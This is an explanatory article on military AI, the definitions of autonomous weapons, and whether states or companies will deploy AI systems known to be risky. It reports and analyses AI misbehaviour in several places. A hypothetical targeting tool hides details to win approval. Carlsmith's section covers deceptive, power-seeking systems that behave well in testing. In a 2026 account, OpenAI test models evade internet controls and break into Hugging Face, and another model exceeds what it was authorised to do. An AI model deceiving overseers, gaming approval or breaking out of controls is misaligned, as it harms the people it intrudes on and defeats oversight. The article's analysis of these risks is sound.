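# Military AI and the Arms-Race Argument for Deploying Risky Systems

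## What military AI is and what counts as deploying it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or judgment, such as recognising a vehicle in a video feed, ranking possible targets or writing code. Some of it is built into weapons, but most of it runs on ordinary computers and helps people sort information. All of it can fail, sometimes in ways its makers did not foresee. People disagree about whether anyone will widely use an AI system that those in charge know is risky, and whether military rivalry affects that.

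According to the restraint claim, nobody will deploy AI at scale if they know it is seriously risky, because anyone who could deploy it can also see the danger. The long-standing objection is that military competition may lead a state that fears a faster rival to field a system it does not trust. Some people go further and make the arms-race argument that a state should deploy a risky system because a rival's lead would be worse than the system's failure.

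Similar reasoning has appeared in official documents. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces pick targets, without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's account of the text, the drafters wrote that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems", but conceded that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services.

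### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. Contrary to two common assumptions, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot makes every decision about force. Nor does an autonomous weapon have to contain AI, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target can be enough.

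Autonomous weapons suit air defence because missiles and drones can arrive faster than people can approve shots at them. A current example is Merops, an AI-powered anti-drone system that took part in a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025. It acts as an autonomous weapon only when the system, rather than its crew, chooses which incoming drone to hit, and the label "AI-powered" doesn't tell readers which of them chooses.

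Decision-support software finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, announced one of the more ambitious examples, a network of AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) meant to bring commanders information faster. He promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that the US military still mainly uses narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He wrote that these tools greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran but did not bring strategic success.

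Military staff also use general-purpose language models, the kind of system behind commercial chatbots, much as office workers do. These models produce text or code on request, and their developers did not build them for war. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that has set terms since 8 September 2026 for programmers who write software with AI help. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, a human must approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must keep a record of the models they used. The precautions make sense because some of this code goes into software that missions depend on, so a chatbot's mistakes can affect a mission even though the chatbot is far from being a weapon.

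### Where a weapon becomes autonomous

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's (since rebranded the Department of War) *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

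Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends mainly on the word "select". A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, find and track possible targets, point them out to its operator, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact, but it may not choose the target. The operator can choose a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but the department rules out choosing a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank.

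Take a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Suppose the crew gives it a box on the map and a model of tank, and launches it. The crew has chosen a class of target and a place, and the munition will choose the tank. By the department's definition it is autonomous. If the same munition sends pictures back and waits for its operator to pick out one tank, it is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. (The department still counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous when it decides which weapons need senior approval.)

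An attack drone's operator might see a truck on a screen, mark it, and let the drone lock on and fly the last stretch alone, perhaps because jamming is about to cut the radio link. The drone is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the truck, even if nobody can call it off in the last seconds.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to draw for missiles that switch on their seekers only after launch. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A crew meets that test if it fires at a column it has just seen, but not if it fires the same missile into a forest where there might be tanks, because the seeker then selects the target. An outsider who inspected the missile could not tell which use its owner intended.

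### Why states dispute the definition

Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions need updating. The Pentagon is pushing to put AI into weapons, but there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The disagreement matters more between states, because the definition determines which systems any future rule would cover. Diplomats have argued over the definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

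The word "lethal" was one point of contention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records an objection that lethality is an effect of a weapon's use rather than a fixed property of the weapon, and that autonomous weapons can also wound people or wreck objects. The chair kept the word but added a sentence to address the objection. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, the category covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, and a system stays in the category even if it can be used without killing anyone.

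Another dispute was over whether the category should depend on what a system was designed for, or on its primary function, as some proposals suggested. The chair told the group in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that it had considered such proposals and had not adopted them, and that what matters is what a system can do. Under a purpose test, a manufacturer could take a weapon out of the category by declaring that its main mode leaves the choice of targets to a human. The Pentagon's wording is looser, since "semi-autonomous" depends on what a weapon is *intended* to do. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose owners never intend to let it, might therefore fall within the international category but count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. The two agree on target groups, since the chair, like the Pentagon, distinguished a formation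 that the attackers have identified from a class of objects from which the system chooses.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations committee, but not everyone read the text the same way. Turkey put on record that it understood the characterisation as purely descriptive, that references to human control did not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that nothing in the report should hinder legitimate research or industry. By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, insisted in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that states must not weaken or narrow the definition. Some of the dispute is unnecessary, because a weapon can fall under the definition and still be legal. The December draft prohibits only some uses of such weapons,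 and it is still undecided whether any of the draft will become binding law.

### People in the loop, and systems beyond control

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each attack, and on the loop when a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon calls "operator-supervised". It must be designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether they can in practice depends on how much time the weapon leaves them.

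US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed this out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive was reissued in 2023. The phrase did not appear in the policy then in force. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for argument about what is appropriate. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine of April 2026 describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Both can be true, because the official was describing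 present practice and the doctrine concerns the future.

The loop is the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces usually list them as find, fix (establish where the target is), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage and assess. Decision-support software mostly helps with the steps before the strike, while an autonomous weapon selects the target and strikes it. A person who approves a strike is therefore in the loop, but can still depend on software for every earlier step, including which targets the person sees.

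Alignment, a term from AI safety research, is how far an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. It differs from accuracy. For example, developers might train a targeting tool to produce proposals that officers approve, and the tool might learn to leave out details that make officers hesitate. It could identify every vehicle correctly and still be badly misaligned, because it pursues approval rather than the sound targets its users wanted.

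Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A drone that has lost its radio link is also out of reach, but only until its battery runs down. The experts' December draft includes measures against this smaller problem in weapons. Under these measures, users should be able to deactivate a weapon in good time, or it should disable itself, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly through learning in the field. Neither these measures nor Directive 3000.09 extends far beyond weapons. The directive exempts cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover language models on staff computers.

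### Four meanings of "risky"

People who argue about whether anyone would deploy a risky system often have different risks in mind.

A system may be unreliable, meaning that it does not do what its designers and users intended. The Pentagon's list of causes includes human error, software bugs, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations. It is most concerned about an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The directive requires risk to be acceptable, and its glossary explains that minimising failure does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets. An armed force can therefore follow its own rules while fielding a weapon that it knows will sometimes fail.

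A system may also be unlawful because of its effects. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The December draft would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. A weapon can break the law even when it works as designed. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it briefly carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that still lists the bus as a target after the soldiers have left will hit it anyway. The ICRC sees even greater difficulty with weapons that target people, because soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are no longer lawful targets. It finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which the risk of attacking such soldiers would be small.

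A system may also be escalatory, meaning that it makes war more likely or harder to contain. Steckler warns that carelessly delegating lethal decisions to machines could lower the threshold for conflict. This risk can exist without the others. Even if a weapon never missed and its use was always lawful, a government might enter a war it would otherwise have avoided because fewer of its own soldiers would die.

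Finally, a system may be beyond control, in the sense of "loss of control" described above. This would be the most serious of the four, and battlefield records are least useful for assessing it because it concerns systems more capable and general than a munition.

The restraint claim is much more plausible for some of these risks than for others. Commanders routinely accept unreliable equipment, and the people endangered by an unlawful weapon are often not the ones who decide to use it. But a system that might escape everyone's control threatens its owner as well as the enemy, which gives the owner a self-interested reason to hold back.

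### What counts as deployment at scale

"Deployment" is just as hard to define. The Pentagon defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use, or placing it into such use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. A single prototype in the hands of one unit can meet that definition. Deployment at scale means routine use across a force or an economy, rather than a trial or a single mission. The 7 October report *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a programme that is a trial by this measure, however sensitive the material it handles. A live-fire demonstration is also a trial. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but wide use may not follow.

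Purchases are also weak evidence of deployment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed anti-drone systems to the troops. Under the memorandum, buying, testing or delivering a system does not count as success until operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. This second instruction resembles the arms-race argument, though on a smaller scale and for defensive systems, because it treats waiting as a danger.

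The US military has deployed rather little autonomy so far by the stricter measure. Decision support is spreading, but Steckler found that drones still need considerable involvement from their pilots. He attributes the slow pace to culture, bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base, and only partly to distrust of the technology. He thinks a total war with a rival such as China would remove most of these barriers, except the technical and industrial ones, which can't be fixed quickly however urgent the need. A low rate of deployment in peacetime is therefore poor evidence that anyone is holding back for safety reasons.

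## The claim that risky AI will not be deployed at scale

The restraint claim starts from the fact that most people won't use dangerous products. If engineers had never learned to build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would rarely fly, rather than crash every day. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives this example to explain why a technology can be hard to make safe and still hurt few people.

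As a bare prediction that people will be sensible, the claim is weak, because people often aren't. A stronger version spells out what has to be true for caution to win:

1. People see the risk before the system is in wide use.
2. Whoever deploys the system bears enough of the harm from a failure to care about it.
3. People who object can stop the deployment.
4. Waiting costs less than failure would.

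Caution depends on someone recognizing the danger. Self-interest and outside opposition can partly substitute for each other. A manufacturer that pays for its own accidents needs little supervision, and a regulator that can keep a reckless manufacturer's product off the market may prevent it from doing harm. The disadvantages of waiting matter to everyone who can influence the decision, including the regulator, who may also worry about a foreign rival.

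Carlsmith's sketch of how people make such decisions shows how the premises interact. Those in charge have some estimate of the chance that the system will fail badly. They weigh the costs of failure by that chance and the benefits of success by the remaining probability, then compare the total with their alternatives, such as more testing. Write p for the chance of failure, G for the gain if the system works, H for the harm to the deployer if it doesn't, and W for the value of waiting. The deployer goes ahead if

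(1 − p) × G − p × H > W

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 1% chance of failure. Success would gain the deployer 10, while failure would do 500 of harm to the deployer and 5,000 to the world as a whole. Waiting is worth 0. The deployer expects 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 from deploying, so it goes ahead. If it had to bear all of the harm, it would expect 9.9 − 50 = −40.1, and it would wait. Now suppose that waiting would let a rival take a lead that left the deployer 60 worse off. Deploying at −40.1 is then better than waiting at −60, so even a deployer that bears all of the harm goes ahead. Carlsmith calls his own version a toy model, and this one is simpler still because it leaves out the profit a system might earn before it fails.

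### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for expecting caution in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. In their view the risks arise mostly from deployment, so danger need not grow quickly even if laboratory research advances quickly.

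Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because nobody can test a complicated model in every situation in which it will be used. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, that seemed accurate when the company checked it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment.

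The sepsis tool gives hospitals good reason to be careful with the next such tool, but it is weaker evidence that people see risks before use, since its flaw was discovered during use on real patients.

Self-driving cars fit the argument better. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. Developers could expand those conditions only a little each round without endangering people, and the process took over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours because nobody gets hurt in a simulated game.

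Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI, arguing that a system has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A system might also behave well only during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, and point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help catch deception.

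The claim allows for companies that are not careful by nature. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all competed by neglecting safety, because workers and customers bore most of the harm. Regulation ended those races by making the companies pay for that harm. On this account, deployers often care about harm only because someone else had the power to make them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the market has rewarded safety in self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after earning a reputation for lax safety. Tesla was still facing lawsuits when they wrote. Four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is unusually easy to blame on the manufacturer. They give social media as a counterexample. TikTok pushed its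 competitors towards algorithmic feeds, researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds do, and regulators were slow to act.

They see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race to deploy unsafe AI, because the accidents would happen mostly at home. They compare AI to nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and fear of local accidents set off a backlash that held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. They concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry could win, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI.

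### The military exception

Narayanan and Kapoor write, "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis", because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need separate study. They make the same reservation about the nuclear comparison, accepting that weapons may be the right analogy for military AI. Their essay therefore doesn't support the claim that generals will hold back from deploying risky AI.

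In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan takes up the military case they left out. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that the pressures that slow the adoption of civilian AI are weak in armed forces and sometimes speed it up instead. A hospital has little to gain from being first to use an untested tool, but a commander can gain a lot from a small advantage in speed and has to plan for the possibility that the enemy already has it. Sullivan points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

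The losses from failure also fall on different people. If a weapons project fails, taxpayers pay for it, and if a weapon misidentifies its target, nearby civilians may die. Sullivan's clearest example is "Test in Ukraine", a programme that lets foreign arms makers try their products in combat and get feedback almost immediately. The companies save months of waiting for permits, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences if something goes wrong.

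Sullivan also doubts that anyone will notice failures. A judge can catch a chatbot's invented legal citation by looking it up, but after an airstrike there may be nobody who knows who was in the building, and the people who ordered it have reasons to believe they were right. He cites military researchers who traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring cause. Secrecy rules also keep outside experts from the data they would need to check a system's record.

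Sullivan makes a good case that the constraints that limit civilian deployment of risky AI are weak in war. His claim that military AI is "in a full sprint" is more doubtful, at least for the United States, where Steckler found slow uptake.

The claim is strongest for nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no political leader would hand "the most important decision of their lives" to a machine, because in a democracy any proposal to do so would cause a public outcry and end careers, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to hand over big decisions. The article adds that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". On this view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree to keep AI out of launch decisions because neither would have considered the alternative.

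That seems right about the launch decision itself, where handing over control means giving up personal power. It doesn't carry over easily to a drone that picks out vehicles along a front line, which takes no authority away from a president and may never come to the public's attention. AI Frontiers also rules out the possibility that leaders would follow an AI's advice against their own judgment, but that judgment depends on reports from warning systems, and software may already have sorted those reports.

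### Why someone might deploy anyway

Carlsmith worries about AI that makes plans, understands its own situation and is very good at something that confers power, such as hacking or persuasion. He asks why anyone would deploy such a system if it would seek power in ways its makers never intended.

He takes the reasons for restraint seriously. If makers of cleaning robots can't stop them from killing cats, he expects few profitable cleaning robots rather than many dead cats. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Some failures would even kill the people responsible, so anyone working on a doomsday virus would have a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory.

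Carlsmith expects trouble from systems that are useful and pass their tests but would seek power in some situation the tests didn't cover, rather than from systems that plainly misbehave, which he doesn't expect people to deploy. To show how strong the temptation to deploy could be, he imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment, though they have no particular wish to help humans. If a pandemic started, the pressure to use the chimps would be enormous, and anyone who refused to use them for business or war would lose to someone who did. Over time people would give them more influence, and eventually some of the chimps would be in a position to take power.

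Deception would make this worse, because a system that seeks influence has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than its owners would like.

In such cases the people in charge don't know how dangerous the system is. This doesn't contradict the restraint claim, which concerns only AI that people know to be seriously risky. But the claim then offers little reassurance, because a dangerous system is deployed anyway.

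Carlsmith also describes pressures on people who know the risks. A deployer may gain a lot from a system while most of the possible harm falls on others, much as a factory owner profits from burning coal. Each deployment may add only a little to the total risk, even if together they add up to a catastrophe. He says the comparison with carbon emissions is imperfect because an AI disaster could hurt the deployer quickly and personally, but he doubts that this would always deter them. People have risked their lives for glory, national strength and military victory, and he thinks some would knowingly accept a real chance of their own death for a big enough prize, with military conflict as one likely setting.

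Competition can also push developers to deploy risky systems. A developer that would like to spend another year on safety may cut that work short if a rival is close behind. The rival may then cut its own testing, which gives the first developer a reason to cut more. Carlsmith calls this a possibility. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't generally compete by selling ever more dangerous drugs, perhaps because regulators and courts stop them.

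The number of developers also matters, because the least cautious of them may decide what happens. Suppose that each of 20 developers independently has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one will probably deploy. Real developers' decisions aren't independent, since they read the same research and may face the same laws. One reckless deployment also falls short of deployment at scale, but it could lead to it if other developers felt they had to follow.

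The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, is more hopeful. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should see small failures well before a catastrophe, and "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing". Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and thinks they would help, but gives several reasons not to rely on them. Developers may fix the symptom, for example by penalising lies, and end up with a system that tells only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems will also be better at avoiding detection, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. Some people will understand the warning and carry on, as they have with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

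### What AI companies did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The main model involved was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

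This is close to the kind of warning Garfinkel had in mind, because it was obvious and came before release. But an outside company had already been broken into, even though nobody had decided to deploy anything. Carlsmith had allowed for similar cases of "unintentional deployment", in which a system escapes its test environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it. The restraint claim is about what people choose to release, so it doesn't apply to a system that escapes.

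OpenAI's response is the best civilian evidence for restraint. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

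At the start of September, Jeremy Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had also temporarily paused some of its training.

In these cases, people saw a problem before release and the company that would have profited held back. The cases are weaker evidence of whether companies will wait when they have a lot to lose by waiting. Two weeks is a short delay, and a company loses less by pausing when a competitor is pausing too. Shelving a finished model is a bigger sacrifice, although it is easier for a company that already sells other models.

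Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its own promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy publicly commits the company to safeguards as its models become more capable, and the policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge. As Semafor explained in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

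That is close to an admission that how much a company loses by waiting depends on its competitors. A company with a long lead can stop and still be ahead when it resumes, but it can't in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. If every leading company adopted the same condition and none had a clear lead, none would be required to stop. The later pause shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its policy requires. But the pause was temporary and affected only part of its training, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if stopping meant falling behind.

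Governments can also insist on caution. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration made companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities before release. As a result, when Hugging Face was under attack, it couldn't use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. Withholding a capability has drawbacks even when the reasons are good, and they grow if someone abroad offers the same capability. Companies that object to what a government wants don't always prevail. Sullivan notes that the Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's model in Iran within a day of labelling the company a security risk for restricting military use.

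Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the scope of their argument. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of AI and jobs but thought AI's dangers were serious enough to justify restricting what companies release. He summarized their position as saying that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Societies got through that period with steamboats and cars, though some people died. That precedent is much less reassuring for a system that people might be unable to switch off, because they may not get a second try.

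In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that slow adoption was never meant to protect against deliberate misuse. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on a new system, but an attacker doesn't. They estimate that rivals, and states in particular, can match the most advanced models within months, so withholding a model delays them only briefly. They would use that time to build resilience, for instance by finding and fixing weak points in the software that hospitals and power grids use. In their 2025 essay, they had already set aside cyberattacks on foreign countries as misuse rather than accident. A state that wants to use AI to break into a rival's networks is an attacker in this sense, so the slow pace of adoption in hospitals and airlines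 won't hold it back.

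## How drones and air defences came to act without an operator

Two problems in combat push armed forces to let weapons act alone. The enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and an attack can arrive faster than people can approve shots at it. In either case, a commander who doesn't trust the machine very much may still use it, because he only has to think it will do better than a pilot who has lost the link or a gunner who has run out of time.

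### Jamming and the last stretch of the flight

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. A pilot watches through its camera and steers it by radio all the way to the target. According to an estimate in The Straits Times, drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. This figure covers drones of every kind, including those that a pilot steers to the end.

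A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses. Radio signals weaken with distance, so a jammer on a tank has little effect on a drone several kilometres away but can drown out the pilot's signal once the drone gets close. The pilot's signal also fades as the drone dives, because trees and hills block it. Pilots therefore tend to lose contact just before impact.

The simplest remedy is terminal guidance, which lets the drone fly the last stretch by itself:

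1. The pilot flies until the target is visible and marks it on the screen.
2. A small computer on the drone stores that patch of the picture.
3. In each new frame, the computer looks for the closest match near the target's last position.
4. It measures how far the match is from where it should be in the picture, and steers to correct the difference.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times a second and need no radio. The computer only follows a pattern that a person picked out, so it doesn't have to recognise a tank. This makes the system cheap but easy to confuse. If the target drives behind trees or into smoke, the computer may lose it or lock on to something similar nearby. Such a drone is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

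A short calculation shows why jamming makes this worth having. Let q be the chance that the radio link survives until impact, h the chance of a hit if it does, and g the chance that the drone hits by itself if the link fails. Then

chance of a hit = q × h + (1 − q) × g

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 60% and that heavy jamming leaves q at 30%. Without guidance, g is 0 and the drone hits 18% of the time. Guidance that works half the time raises the hit rate to 53%. With little jamming, q is 90% and the same guidance raises the hit rate only from 54% to 59%, so even mediocre guidance becomes more useful as jamming gets heavier.

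The gain is even larger in the best-known real figures. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10–20% for drones under manual control and about 70–80% for those with autonomous navigation. At those rates, a unit needs on average five to ten manually controlled drones for each hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. These are wartime estimates, not results from a trial in which the same crews attacked the same targets with both kinds. Much of what outsiders know about these drones also comes from the units that fly them and the companies that sell them, and both have reasons to report success. The claim that guidance helps a lot under jamming is more credible than any particular estimate of how much it helps.

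### Handing over more of the mission

Terminal guidance does not help if the pilot loses the link before finding a target. The next step is to let the drone navigate by itself. Jammers also block satellite navigation, so some drones work out where they are by comparing the ground below with stored images. They can then cross a jammed area and reconnect with their pilots on the other side.

A drone that flies without a pilot may still attack a target that people chose. Russia's Geran-2, a version of the Iranian Shahed, can fly itself hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that its crew entered before launch. In that mode, it hits whatever is there, even if the coordinates are wrong or the target has moved.

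A drone can select targets once its makers add software trained to recognise military vehicles from pictures. The drone searches an area until the software finds a close enough match. Ukraine's Saker Scout is an early example. Its maker said in 2023 that the drone could recognise dozens of kinds of Russian equipment and had carried out a small number of attacks by itself. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and choose its own targets. Both sources had an interest in what they claimed, since the company was selling its drone and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy weapon.

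Recognising a target is also harder than following a patch of pixels. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, including some captured from each other, so correctly identifying a T-72 doesn't establish whose it is. A drone crew can reduce the risk of hitting friendly vehicles by attacking only in areas where it expects none. The safety of the attack then depends on how well the crew knows the area and how long that knowledge stays accurate.

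Nobody has published a reliable count of how many strikes happen this way. *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Главком that relays a Washington Post report, describes both sides as relying more and more on autonomous strike systems but gives no figures. Bondar treated full autonomy as a goal that Ukraine had not reached. News reports may use "AI drones" both for drones that finish their own dive and for drones that choose their own targets, so a rise in the number of AI drones could consist mostly of the first kind.

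Jamming puts military units under severe pressure to make their drones autonomous, but they have sometimes found ways to keep a pilot in control. Crews can change frequencies or relay the signal through a second drone. Russian and Ukrainian units also fly large numbers of drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the commands without radio. The cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag, but it lets a person control the drone until impact.

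### Thirty drones in sixty seconds

Jamming cuts the operator off from the weapon. In air defence the operator may have a perfect connection and still not have enough time.

Suppose 30 drones arrive at a base within 60 seconds. Each shot needs approval from one of two operators, who take 10 seconds per decision. Together they can review 12 drones in that minute. Even if every approved shot hits, the other 18 drones get through.

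The base could hire more operators, and five could review all 30 drones if they never reviewed the same one twice. But the attacker can send 60 drones next time, and the base would then need ten operators on duty around the clock. Extra drones are usually much cheaper than extra trained crews. The attacker could also send the original 30 closer together, so that they all arrive within 20 seconds. Each operator would then have time for only two decisions, and the base would need 15 operators.

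Operators could instead decide faster. If each decision takes four seconds, two people can get through all 30. This keeps a person in the loop, but that person may only have time to agree with the computer.

Approval in advance saves more time. Operators who see 30 drones flying together on the radar can approve an attack on the whole formation in one decision, and the weapon can still be semi-autonomous. If they instead approve attacks on anything that enters a certain area at a certain speed during the next hour, they have approved a class of targets, and the weapon is autonomous.

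Finally, the operators can switch the system to automatic fire. This removes the delay for human decisions, but the gun still needs time to engage each drone. If it needs three seconds, it can engage 20 drones in a minute instead of 12, and the base needs a second gun to deal with the rest.

In automatic mode, the operators can still watch and stop the system. But two operators with 60 seconds each have only four seconds between them for each of the 30 drones. If a sound decision takes 10 seconds, they can't make one about every target. They can decide whether to leave the system on, and they may notice an obvious mistake. If one of the 30 is actually a friendly aircraft, its crew's safety depends mainly on whether the system identifies it correctly.

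Long before modern AI, armed forces accepted weapons that could fire without an operator. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew puts it in automatic mode. Aegis, the system that coordinates the weapons on many American warships, also has an automatic mode. The US Army began using a land version of Phalanx to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells in the 2000s.

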